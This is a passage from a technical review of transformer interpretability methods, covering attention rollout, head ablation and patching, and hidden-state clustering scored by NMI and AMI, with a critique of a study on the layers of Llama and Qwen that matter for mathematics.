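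Abdelhalim and colleagues also report that hidden states soon became mixtures of several positions. By the middle layers, the states' cosine similarity to the original embeddings had dropped substantially, although again they give no figures. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A drop doesn't prove that the original token is unrecoverable. If later updates add a vector at right angles to the embedding and three times as long, the similarity falls to 0.32, but the embedding is still part of the sum. Those updates could also come from MLPs, which don't mix positions. Training a probe to identify the original token at each layer would test more directly whether the token is recoverable.

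### Scaling weights by the value vectors

The simplest repair is to measure the length of what a head moves. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O$$

and replace each attention weight with the length of the vector it contributes, ‖α f(x)‖. This includes the output matrix W_O, which can lengthen or shorten the value vector.

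BERT is well known for giving its separator tokens a lot of attention, but with this change they turn out to contribute little, because their vectors tend to be shortest where their attention weights are largest (rank correlation −0.69). This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. BERT also tends to give common words shorter vectors, which the weights alone did not reveal.

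The correction matters less for ordinary words. Within a typical head, the vectors' lengths varied by about 22% around their average. For tokens other than separators, punctuation and BERT's start marker, the lengths had almost no correlation with the attention weights.

A contribution's length still doesn't determine its effect. Two contributions of length 0.5 can cancel out if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector can point in a direction that later layers don't use. The measure also covers only the attention step, so it can't correct for mixing in earlier layers or for what the MLPs do.

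### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to trace attention back to the input tokens. For each layer, a researcher averages the attention patterns of all the heads and then averages the result with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection. Multiplying these matrices across layers gives

$$R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)$$

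Row i of R divides the credit for position i among the input tokens.

Suppose a decoder-only model reads two tokens. In layer 1, the second position puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on itself. Averaging with the identity matrix turns these weights into 0.4 and 0.6. In layer 2, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which become 0.3 and 0.7. After both layers, the first token's share of the second position is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the second token's is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The layer 2 pattern alone doesn't include what layer 1 had already mixed into the second position from the first token.

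Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with gradients and with the effect of blanking out each token better than raw attention did. But *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that they compared rollout with only one other method of assigning relevance, raw attention, and used no benchmark independent of the BERT model they were studying.

Rollout also drastically simplifies the model. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that rollout assumes the identities of the input tokens combine linearly according to the attention weights. It ignores the MLPs and the value vectors, and it gives the residual connection the same share in every layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the results as a description of the rollout matrices, not of how the hidden states change.

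This problem gets worse with depth in decoder-only models. The first position can attend only to itself, so any credit it receives stays there. If the second position in the example had the layer 1 weights in every layer, its own token's share after 12 layers would be 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. Rollout would give the first token nearly all the credit, regardless of how the model used it. Rollout also gives the same result for every possible output, so it can't show why the model preferred "are" to "is".

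### Removing and patching heads

Ablation and patching can test whether a head matters. Researchers often ablate a head by setting its output to zero, but replacing the output with its average over many texts disturbs the model less. Patching is more specific. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The key to the cabinet", save one head's output at "cabinet" and insert it into a run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the head's output was enough to change the number of the verb.

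*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews what such experiments have established. Heads specialize in different functions, but models can often lose many of them without failing badly. Heads with readable patterns are often dispensable, and some critical heads are hard to interpret. Heads can also work against each other, so removing one sometimes improves performance. The review is more reliable on these general points than on numbers. For example, it cites Serrano and Smith for correlations across BERT's heads, but they didn't test BERT.

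The best evidence that heads have distinct functions comes from removing or suppressing specific heads and finding selective effects. The review describes an experiment by Basile and colleagues in which removing heads associated with countries worsened answers to geography questions but not to other questions. Suppressing heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output more than suppressing random heads did.

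Redundancy makes negative results harder to interpret. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the model's preference for "are" over "is", and everything else subtracts 1. The total is 3. Removing either head leaves 1, so the model still writes "are" and neither head seems necessary. Removing both leaves −1, and the model writes "is". Some backup heads become active only after another head is removed, which makes the problem worse. This is called the hydra effect.

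The link between readable patterns and importance depends on how researchers remove heads. Wen and colleagues compare two studies from 2019. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in an otherwise unchanged BERT and found that the most important ones usually didn't have readable patterns. Voita, Talbot and colleagues penalized a translation model for keeping heads while it continued to train, and most of the surviving heads had recognizable functions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the remaining heads could adapt only in the second study. Heads that adapt, however, may no longer have the functions they had in the original model.

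Kadem and Zheng add that ablation can push a model into states it never normally enters, so some of the damage may be an artefact of the method. If a head has several functions, removing it shows that the head matters but not which function was responsible. Testing every head in a large model takes thousands of runs.

Ablating a head also tests its whole output, not its attention pattern. To test the pattern, a researcher can keep the value vectors and replace only the attention weights. The replacements can be equal weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter used when training their LSTMs, or weights from another prompt of the same length. If the model's output stays the same, the model didn't need that particular pattern on that input, even if the pattern looked easy to interpret.

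## Clustering hidden states and comparing the groups between layers

Clustering groups a layer's hidden states by distance, without labels. A typical study has four steps.

1. Choose the texts, and which tokens in them to study, such as every noun or only the last token of each prompt.
2. Run the model and store the hidden state at each chosen token after every layer.
3. Run a clustering algorithm on each layer's hidden states separately.
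4. Read the groups, score them against known labels, or compare them with another layer's groups.

The most common algorithm is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm picks k random points as centres. It assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its hidden states, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose four hidden states have one entry each, with values of 1, 2, 9 and 11, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. At first, only the 1 goes to the first centre, so the second centre moves to the average of the other three values, 7.33. The 2 is now closer to the first centre and switches groups. The centres move to 1.5 and 10, and the algorithm stops.

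Hierarchical clustering starts with every hidden state in its own group and merges two groups at a time. Under a popular rule, Ward's criterion, each step makes the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between each hidden state and the centre of its group. In the example, merging 1 and 2 adds 0.5, merging 9 and 11 adds 2, and merging the two pairs adds 72.25. That jump suggests two natural groups. The mergers also form a tree, which shows how small groups combine into larger ones.

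Researchers can read the words in each group and try to name what the words have in common. If the tokens already have labels, researchers can score the groups against those labels, as Jawahar and colleagues did for phrases in BERT. They can also measure how closely one layer's groups agree with another's, without needing labels or people to read the groups, as Nepal and colleagues did for Llama and Qwen models.

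### Scoring how far two groupings agree

K-means numbers its groups arbitrarily, so group 1 at one layer may correspond to group 2 at the next. The numbering doesn't affect mutual information, which depends only on which tokens are grouped together.

Suppose a text contains eight tokens: four numbers and four operators such as "+". An early layer separates the numbers from the operators perfectly, but a later layer mixes them a little.

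| | Later group A | Later group B |
|---|---|---|
| Early group 1 (numbers) | 3 | 1 |
| Early group 2 (operators) | 1 | 3 |

The entropy of a grouping U is the uncertainty about which group a random token belongs to:

$$H(U) = -\sum_u p(u) \log_2 p(u)$$

Each layer has two groups of four, so both entropies are 1 bit. The mutual information is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the token's group at the other layer is known:

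$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v) \log_2 \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Each cell with three tokens contributes 3/8 × log₂(1.5), or 0.219 bits, and each cell with one token contributes 1/8 × log₂(0.5), or −0.125. The total is 0.189 bits. Normalized mutual information (NMI) divides this by the average of the two entropies:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(U;V)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U) + H(V)\right)} = \frac{0.189}{1} = 0.189$$

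Some papers divide by a different kind of average, so their scores may not be comparable. NMI also drops sharply when only a few tokens change groups. Here, six of the eight tokens are still with most of their original group, but NMI is only 0.189 out of a possible 1.

Even 0.189 overstates the agreement. There are 70 ways to choose which four tokens go into later group A. Two of them match the early groups perfectly and have a mutual information of 1 bit, 32 give the 3–1 split above, and 36 give an even split with no mutual information. The average is (2 × 1 + 32 × 0.189)/70, or 0.115. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts this chance level:

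$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I(U;V) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right) - E[I]} = \frac{0.189 - 0.115}{1 - 0.115} = 0.083$$

Almost half of the random groupings (34 of 70) agree with the early layer at least this well, so the example is hardly evidence that the two layers group tokens alike. As *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (2023) explains, random groupings score above zero on average because mutual information can't be negative.

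Chance agreement is higher with fewer tokens and more groups. If each of the eight tokens is its own group at both layers, the mutual information and both entropies are 3 bits, so NMI is 1 regardless of what the model does. If only the later layer has single-token groups, NMI is still 0.5. AMI is 0 in that case, because shuffling the tokens would never change the mutual information.

*FastAMI* (2023) warns that AMI still favours groupings with more clusters when researchers compare several groupings with one fixed reference. The simplest precaution in a layer sweep is to use the same number of clusters at every layer.

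### Categories nobody chose in advance

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clearly showed that clustering can find things nobody had decided to look for. They ran a 12-layer BERT model on 250,000 sentences from news articles and used hierarchical clustering to sort each layer's hidden states into 1,000 groups. Three annotators then read 279 random groups from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 of the groups (87%) to be meaningful.

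Many of these groups were finer than standard linguistic categories. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its nearest neighbour in the tree contained those used for sums of money, although a part-of-speech scheme has a single label for both. Land, sea and flying animals were in separate groups. Another group combined words such as "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", even though the sentences did not mention the workers' sex.

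Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 groups with existing categories, and counted a match if at least 90% of a group's tokens had the same label. Only 297 groups, or 30%, matched a part of speech. The other 70% were not necessarily new discoveries, because the share of matches rose to 50% when the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes. A group that mixes singular and plural nouns, for instance, then counted as a match.

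The 87% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. People are good at finding something that a list of words has in common, and the annotators' agreement was substantial but far from perfect (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). If annotators found half as many meaningful groups in a BERT model with random weights, the result would be much more impressive than if they found nearly as many.

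Annotating every layer would have taken too long, so the researchers used the automatic matches to compare layers. Groups of words that shared a string of letters were most common in the embedding layer and became rarer with depth. Groups that matched parts of speech and other grammatical categories were most common in the middle and upper layers. Groups based on a word's position at the start of a sentence appeared mainly in the last layers, which is odd because BERT adds position information to the embeddings. These results resemble layer sweeps for many properties at once. But the grammatical labels came from classifiers built on BERT, so some of BERT's errors may count as matches.

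### Following known labels through the layers

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used clusters to estimate how much information about the input token remains at each layer. They trained transformers of the same design to predict the next token, fill in masked tokens as BERT does, or translate. At each layer, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, grouped their hidden states into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between the cluster and the token. If every cluster contained only one kind of token, the mutual information would equal the entropy of the tokens, which is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

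Information about the input token fell with depth in the next-token model and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked-token model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. This difference fits how the models were trained, since only the masked-token model has to output the token at the same position. Information about the token to be predicted rose with depth in both the masked-token and next-token models.

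These estimates can be too low or too high. A cluster number contains less information than the hidden state it came from, so a low value may mean only that a token's hidden states are no longer close together. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, for example, the number was easy to read with a linear probe but not from distances between hidden states. Estimates can be too high because a table of 10,000 clusters by 1,000 tokens has 10 million cells, and 5 million occurrences leave at least half of them empty, which inflates the mutual information estimate. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are difficult, and they checked their main findings with a method that doesn't use clusters. The shapes of the three curves are more reliable than the individual values.

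Clusters can also form around the task that a prompt sets. Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, trained a six-layer decoder-only model on 50 invented tasks. Each task paired five input symbols with five outputs, and the model had to work out which task to apply from an instruction, also made of symbols. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the input alone didn't identify the task. They clustered the hidden states at the input symbol and measured how well the clusters matched the tasks. The match improved with depth and during training, while the score for the embeddings barely changed.

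To test whether the clusters only reflected similar wording, Wu and Varshney changed one word in some instructions and assigned the result to a new task. Late in training, the clusters mostly separated these instructions from the originals, with an F1 score above 0.9 on the training examples. Instructions with quite different wording also shared a cluster if they set the same task.

Their results for larger models are less convincing. The best layer of LLaMA-7B had an AMI of 0.869, but the labels were just three broad categories: translation, grammar and general knowledge. Prompts in these categories also differ in vocabulary, so they could form clusters even if the model didn't recognize the task. The researchers also used t-SNE to compress the hidden states into a few dimensions whenever this improved the clustering. Because t-SNE tends to exaggerate the gaps between groups, the scores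 are probably higher than the original hidden states would give.

A sudden change in the clusters can show researchers where to intervene. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the hidden state at one of ten tokens and asked the model which token they had altered. At every layer, they ran k-means on the hidden states at the end of the prompt. They used one set of trials to match the clusters to the ten tokens and another to test the match. In all three models, accuracy jumped from one layer to the next, at layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 29 in Gemma 3 12B.

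The researchers then patched attention heads one at a time with outputs from an unaltered run. Correct answers fell most when they patched one or two heads in exactly those layers. When Zou and colleagues forced these heads to attend next to a different token, that token became the models' most frequent answer, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. Clustering had narrowed the search to the right layer, and patching showed that the output depended on it. But the method relied on known labels, since the researchers knew which token they had altered.

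### The number of clusters

K-means always returns the number of groups the researcher requests, whether or not the hidden states form that many. For example, in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) gave seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models 36,308 Reddit comments, each with one of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). When they grouped the hidden states into 28 clusters, the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between clusters and labels peaked at only 0.171 to 0.213, depending on the model.

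They then tried every number of clusters from 2 to 35 at the layer where each model did best. They scored the results by silhouette, which compares each point's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A point with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6, and a point midway between two groups scores about 0. In all seven models, the average silhouette was highest with two clusters, which roughly separated positive from negative emotions.

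The hidden states contained information about more than two kinds of emotion. Linear probes at the same layers predicted the 28 labels with an average F1 score of 0.360 to 0.404, far better than guessing. However, the finer distinctions affected distances between hidden states less than the difference between positive and negative did.

The silhouette score isn't always a useful guide either. Dalvi and colleagues found it unreliable for BERT and chose 1,000 clusters because this avoided both very large groups and many tiny ones. It is better to check whether a conclusion holds when the number of clusters changes. Iyer and colleagues found that related emotions, such as fear and nervousness, shared clusters more often than unrelated ones did, and this held for every number of clusters they tested between 7 and 35.

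### Random starts and the choice of algorithm

K-means can produce different groups from different starting centres. Iyer and colleagues ran it three times with two clusters and measured the agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of items that are together in both groupings or apart in both, and corrects for chance. Agreement ranged from 0.685 to 0.992 across the seven models. For the least stable model, a score near 0.685 between two layers would not be evidence that the grouping had changed. Anyone comparing layers should therefore first cluster the same layer twice and use that score as the highest agreement to expect between layers. Measures that need no clusters, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), avoid the problem.

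*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recommends k-means++, a standard improvement that spreads the starting centres apart, to avoid poor results. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) notes that k-means assumes roughly spherical groups of similar size, and k-means++ doesn't change this. Language data rarely forms such groups, since a few words are very common and most are rare. In experiments on finding words in speech, *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found that hierarchical methods recovered the vocabulary better for this reason.

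Changing the algorithm can also weaken a result. When Iyer and colleagues switched to a form of hierarchical clustering, related emotions shared clusters more often in only 35% to 93% of the configurations they tried, depending on the model. They changed the distance measure and the sample at the same time, so we can't tell which change weakened the result.

### Distances that depend on a few entries

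Clustering depends on the distances between hidden states, and a few entries can dominate those distances. Suppose each hidden state has two entries. One is 1 for numbers and −1 for operators, and the other is 40 early in the text and 60 late in it. An early number is 2 away from an early operator but 20 away from a late number. K-means with two clusters will separate early tokens from late ones and miss the difference between numbers and operators, even though a linear probe could tell numbers from operators perfectly.

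Real models have such entries, which *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls rogue dimensions. It found that they can make Euclidean distance and cosine similarity depend on less than 1% of the entries in a hidden state. They were strongly related to token position and punctuation, and they dominated the models' behaviour less than they dominated these measures. They also made the later layers look worse than they were, which could easily produce a false trend in a layer sweep.

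The usual remedy is to standardize each entry by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, both entries then become 1 or −1, and neither dominates. After this kind of correction, similarities between hidden states matched people's judgements of word similarity more closely, and the apparent decline in later layers disappeared. If a clustering result changes a lot after standardization, it probably depended on a few large entries.

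The choice of text and token can matter just as much. For the smallest Llama model, Iyer and colleagues obtained an AMI of 0.106 when they gave it only the comment and 0.171 when they also asked it to identify the emotion. Averaging the hidden states over the comment, instead of using the end of the prompt, lowered the score from 0.171 to 0.045. Each change was larger than the range of peak scores across the seven models.

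### Memory and human readers

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of hidden states, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the memory it needs. For 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion pairs, and Dalvi and colleagues put the memory requirement at about 400 GB. They cut the number of tokens from about 5 million to 210,000 by discarding function words such as "the" and words that appeared only once or more than ten times.

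This filtering determines what a study can find. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used the same clustering method but discarded words that appeared fewer than five times and kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining word. One study therefore excluded common words and the other excluded rare ones, so neither set of clusters describes everything in a layer.

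Having people label the clusters brings back some of the prior choice of categories that clustering was meant to avoid, because annotators can only name relations they recognize. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the groups their annotators rejected may reflect relations that people don't understand.

Language models can now name clusters on a larger scale. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) sorted 3.9 million tokens into 64 clusters, arranged these in 12 larger groups, and had a language model name them all from examples. The instructions required contrasting names, so each cluster would get a distinctive name even if its contents had no clear theme. A simple check is to give a second reader only the names and see whether they can assign new tokens to the right clusters.

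### Learned codebooks

A newer alternative is vector quantization, which learns the groups with a small neural network. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe a system with three parts. An encoder slightly transforms each hidden state h into a vector z. The system then replaces z with the nearest entry e in a codebook, a list of several hundred learned vectors. Finally, a decoder tries to reconstruct the original hidden state from that entry alone. Training minimizes

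$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + 0.25\, \lVert z - e \rVert^2$$

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The second term keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook. Suppose the codebook contains (0, 0) and (3, 1), and the encoder produces (2.5, 0.8). The squared distances are 6.89 and 0.29, so the token goes to (3, 1), along with every other token closest to that entry. Each codebook entry gradually moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it, much as a centre does in k-means.

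With 500,000 tokens, this method needed 2.5 GB of memory and about 9 minutes, while k-means needed 17.5 GB and about 7 minutes. Hierarchical clustering used 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. The lower memory use compared with k-means may come largely from processing the tokens in small batches, which a version of k-means can also do. Voita and colleagues used that version on 5 million hidden states in 2019.

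The researchers also tested whether the groups affected the models' predictions. They took the last-layer hidden state that determined the model's answer, removed its group's direction, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The table gives the results for two decoder-only models.

| Model and task | Codebook | K-means | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, news topics | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
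| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxic comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, news topics | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, film reviews | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, toxic comments | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

The codebook did clearly better on Llama, but two of the three differences on Qwen were small. On RoBERTa, an encoder model, all three methods performed similarly. Researchers still have to choose the size of the codebook, and training depends on its starting point, although results varied little across three random seeds.

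This version groups the hidden states of one layer at a time. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the decoder to reconstruct a higher layer from a lower one, such as layer 12 of BERT from layer 8. The codebook should then tend to capture information that matters for the computation between the two layers. People shown word clouds of the resulting groups identified the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary clusters. However, the decoder also receives the lower layer's unquantized vectors, so some information can bypass the codebook.

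Removing these groups' directions had mixed effects. In Llama, removing the directions of ordinary clusters reduced a probe's accuracy more than removing codebook directions did on all three tasks. In RoBERTa, removing codebook directions cut a probe's accuracy on film reviews from about 88% to 6%, but this drop can't measure how much information those directions contained. A probe with no information should still classify about half of the reviews correctly if positive and negative ones are equally common. A probe that is wrong 94% of the time still separates the two classes, with the labels reversed, so the removal must have pushed most hidden states across the probe's boundary.

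## A test case: the layers that matter for mathematics in Llama and Qwen

Nepal and colleagues compared each layer's clusters with those of the first layer and plotted the scores as a single curve summarizing the whole model. They used this curve to help explain why a few layers of Llama and Qwen matter so much for mathematics. In the second version of their paper, they argue that probes and attention analysis are less suited to this, because researchers have to choose properties in advance and the methods work less well for generated text.

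The study also contains a large set of ablations, which are better evidence than the curve.

### Removing one layer at a time

The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. They used four variants of each: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; a version trained to follow instructions; one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers; and a distilled version, trained on a stronger model's output. They zeroed one layer at a time and retested the model.

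Two of the tests were mathematical. One used 1,000 school word problems from GSM8K, and the other used MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems from seven branches of mathematics. The third test used 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory.

Removing Qwen's layer 23, or Llama's layer 15 or 18, cut mathematics accuracy by 60 to 80%. The same layers mattered in all four variants and all seven branches. On TriviaQA, the largest drops outside the first few layers were 10 to 30%. The abstract of the first version said that factual recall had no critical layers, while the second says only that the drops were smaller, which fits the numbers better.

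Because the base models already depended on these layers, Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training determines which layers matter and that later training largely doesn't change this. The ablations support this conclusion well for these two families. However, the variants in each family start from the same pre-trained weights, so the eight models are closer to two independent cases than to eight.

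The researchers also removed the attention step and the MLP separately in the instruction-trained models. At Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both contributed to the damage. At Llama's layer 18, removing attention had almost no effect, while removing the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer. Removing the MLP from Qwen's layer 1 or Llama's layer 2 made that model fail completely.

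### Reasoning or arithmetic?

Nepal and colleagues describe these layers as critical for mathematical reasoning, but their sample answers suggest something narrower. One question is how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes, and the answer is 5.

With one layer removed, the base Qwen and Llama models each set up the right calculations but made arithmetic errors. Without layer 23, Qwen divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300, then converted 2,400 minutes into 30 hours instead of 40. Without layer 15, Llama divided 20 by 8 and got 4 instead of 2.5, and later converted 480 minutes into 96 hours instead of 8.

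Two answers are too few to establish what usually goes wrong, but *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* also reports that models lose arithmetic ability when researchers remove layers. Nearly every branch involves some arithmetic, so the damage across all seven could come from bad plans or bad calculations. Sorting the damaged models' wrong answers into these two groups could show which is more common.

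The gap between mathematics and trivia may also be partly due to the length of the answers. If removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 85%, accuracy on a one-step question falls by 14 percentage points. On a ten-step problem, it falls from 90% (0.99¹⁰) to 20% (0.85¹⁰). The same damage to each step would produce roughly the contrast in the study.

The scoring was also more forgiving for trivia. A trivia answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response, whereas a mathematics answer had to contain a final result that a program could extract and check. Long answers and strict scoring affect every layer, so they don't explain why layer 23 matters more than its neighbours. But they make it harder to conclude that the layer is specialized for mathematics.

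### From clusters to a curve

For the clustering, the researchers joined 14 MATH500 problems, two from each branch, and their solutions into one long prompt. They ran it through each model once and stored the hidden state of every token at every layer. They then sorted each layer's hidden states into 50 clusters and calculated the NMI between those clusters and the ones at the first layer's output.

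The score fell in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen and layers 13 to 18 of Llama, which include the critical layers. For a second prompt of 20 trivia questions and answers, the score curve stayed nearly flat. All variants of each model had similar curves.

The stability across variants may be specific to this measure. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that training on chains of thought can change the entropy of a model's middle layers. The results are compatible, because training can change how varied the hidden states are without changing how far the clusters have moved from those of the first layer.

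Nepal and colleagues suggest that, near the critical layers, tokens leave their original syntactic clusters and join tokens that are less similar in syntax but may be more useful for the task. For example, a 3 might start in a cluster of digits and end up with the variable and the equals sign from its own equation. On this account, the model uses the critical layers to relate different types of token to one another, which reasoning requires.

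The overlap between the curve and the ablations is probably more than luck. Six neighbouring layers picked at random would include layer 23 in Qwen about 22% of the time, and both layers 15 and 18 in Llama about 11% of the time. Both would happen together only about 2% of the time, assuming nobody had the ablation results in mind when deciding where each fall began and ended.

But the overlap is loose. Nepal and colleagues write that the critical layers are "precisely" those with the largest transformation, yet the curve falls steadily over six layers in each model, and they single out only one of those layers in Qwen and two in Llama. The curve alone would have given a researcher a shortlist, and ablations were still needed to find the layers that mattered. On TriviaQA, removing a layer could reduce accuracy by up to 30% even though the curve was nearly flat, so a flat curve doesn't mean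 that no layer is important.

Llama's layer 18 also fits the proposed explanation poorly, because the important part of that layer is its MLP. An MLP can make the vectors for a digit and an operator more alike, which would change the clusters, but only attention can move information between tokens. If the model relates tokens that way, it must do so elsewhere, perhaps in layer 15.

### What the tokens regroup into

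An NMI score does not show what the new groups are, so the claim that tokens move towards more useful neighbours needs other evidence.

The prompt suggests another explanation. Nepal and colleagues chose a long prompt with many problems partly because the model would have to keep the problems apart. If it does, tokens from the same problem may cluster together. An early layer might group all the equals signs, and a later one might group each equals sign with the rest of its problem. NMI would then fall sharply, and the new neighbours would be less similar in syntax, even if the model calculated nothing.

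A researcher could test this by labelling each token with its problem number and checking how well the clusters match those labels at each layer, or by running each problem separately. Nepal and colleagues also say that every token can attend to every other token, but in Llama and Qwen a token can't attend to later ones. The model therefore has no other problems to separate the first one from, but it has 13 to separate the last one from.

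Reading the clusters would help as well. *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, started with hidden states from layer 20 of the instruction-trained Qwen 2.5 7B, where the curve begins to fall. It sorted them into 64 clusters, then kept splitting those until there were 2,048. Even the first 64 were interpretable, with groups based on particular words, syntax and meaning. A language model could tell a real cluster from a decoy about 97% of the time. Repeating this at layer 25 and comparing the two sets of clusters would show what kinds of cluster the tokens had moved into.

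The original clusters may also not be syntactic. Nepal and colleagues justify the baseline by citing studies of BERT, including *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019). But van Aken and colleagues studied encoder models trained to answer questions, and they found that BERT's early layers grouped tokens by topic. After a single layer of Llama or Qwen, each cluster might mostly contain repetitions of the same token. An easy comparison of the first layer's clusters with token identities and parts of speech would show what kind of grouping the tokens are drifting away from.

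Using the first layer as the baseline can also hide changes. Take eight tokens, A to H, which three layers divide in different ways:

| Layer | One group | Other group | NMI with first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A B C D | E F G H | 1 |
| 10 | A B E F | C D G H | 0 |
| 20 | A C E G | B D F H | 0 |

The curve is flat between layers 10 and 20, but the NMI between those two layers is also 0, so the tokens have regrouped completely. The nearly flat curve for trivia could hide similar changes. Comparing each layer with the one before it would reveal them.

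### Why the trivia curve might be flat

Nepal and colleagues note that the trivia text has fewer types of token. The mathematics prompt mixes ordinary words with digits, operators, brackets, variables and formatting commands for fractions and vectors, while the trivia prompt is mostly words and names. If the curve falls when different types of token join the same clusters, it can't fall as far on trivia, whether or not the model is reasoning.

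GSM8K offers a way to separate the two explanations because its problems require calculation but are mostly plain English. The researchers had already used it in the ablations. If the curve for a GSM8K prompt also fell in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen, the notation would be a less likely cause. If it stayed flat, the curve would probably be tracking mathematical notation.

The trivia prompt is also much shorter, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the mathematics prompt has 3,500 tokens and the trivia prompt has 500. If we randomly sort each prompt's tokens into 50 equal groups twice, the average NMI between the two groupings is about 0.10 for mathematics and 0.44 for trivia. A fall in AMI from 0.6 to 0.4 would then appear as a fall in NMI from 0.64 to 0.46 for mathematics but only from 0.78 to 0.66 for trivia. A short prompt would make the curve flatter, though it wouldn't remove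 the fall. Nepal and colleagues report no correction for chance. Using AMI and cutting the mathematics prompt to the length of the trivia prompt would correct for this.

Another problem is that recall probably affects only a few positions. The model needs to have retrieved an answer by the end of "Answer:", which appears 20 times in the prompt. Most of the other tokens belong to the questions, so even if the hidden states at those 20 positions regrouped dramatically, the score for the whole prompt would barely change.

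Some of the supplied answers are also odd. The answer given for the question about the last US state to reintroduce alcohol after prohibition is "history of mining in utah", which the model can't have been recalling.

### Does the curve fill the gap?

The argument for the curve is right that researchers don't have to choose a property in advance, such as digits, syntax or the results of calculations. The curve still showed a region where something changes, which is useful when a researcher has no hypothesis.

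However, the curve depends on other choices, most of all the prompt. Like an attention pattern, which describes one head on one text, the curve describes one model on one text. The 14 problems provide thousands of tokens, but they are all in the same prompt, so the results don't show how much the curve would change with 14 different problems.

The clustering curve has no advantage over probes and attention patterns for generated text either, because researchers can collect all three from a finished solution. The models generated their answers in the ablations, but in the clustering they only read the problems with the solutions supplied. This isn't a serious flaw, because a decoder-only model computes essentially the same hidden states whether it reads or generates the text.

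Nepal and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They used a single prompt, tested only two model families of similar size, removed whole layers and components instead of smaller circuits, and relied mainly on accuracy. They say the clustering begins to explain the ablation results, which is a reasonable description. The paper's main conclusion, that the important layers stay the same after pre-training, rests on the ablations, so it would still hold if the curve turned out to be an artefact.

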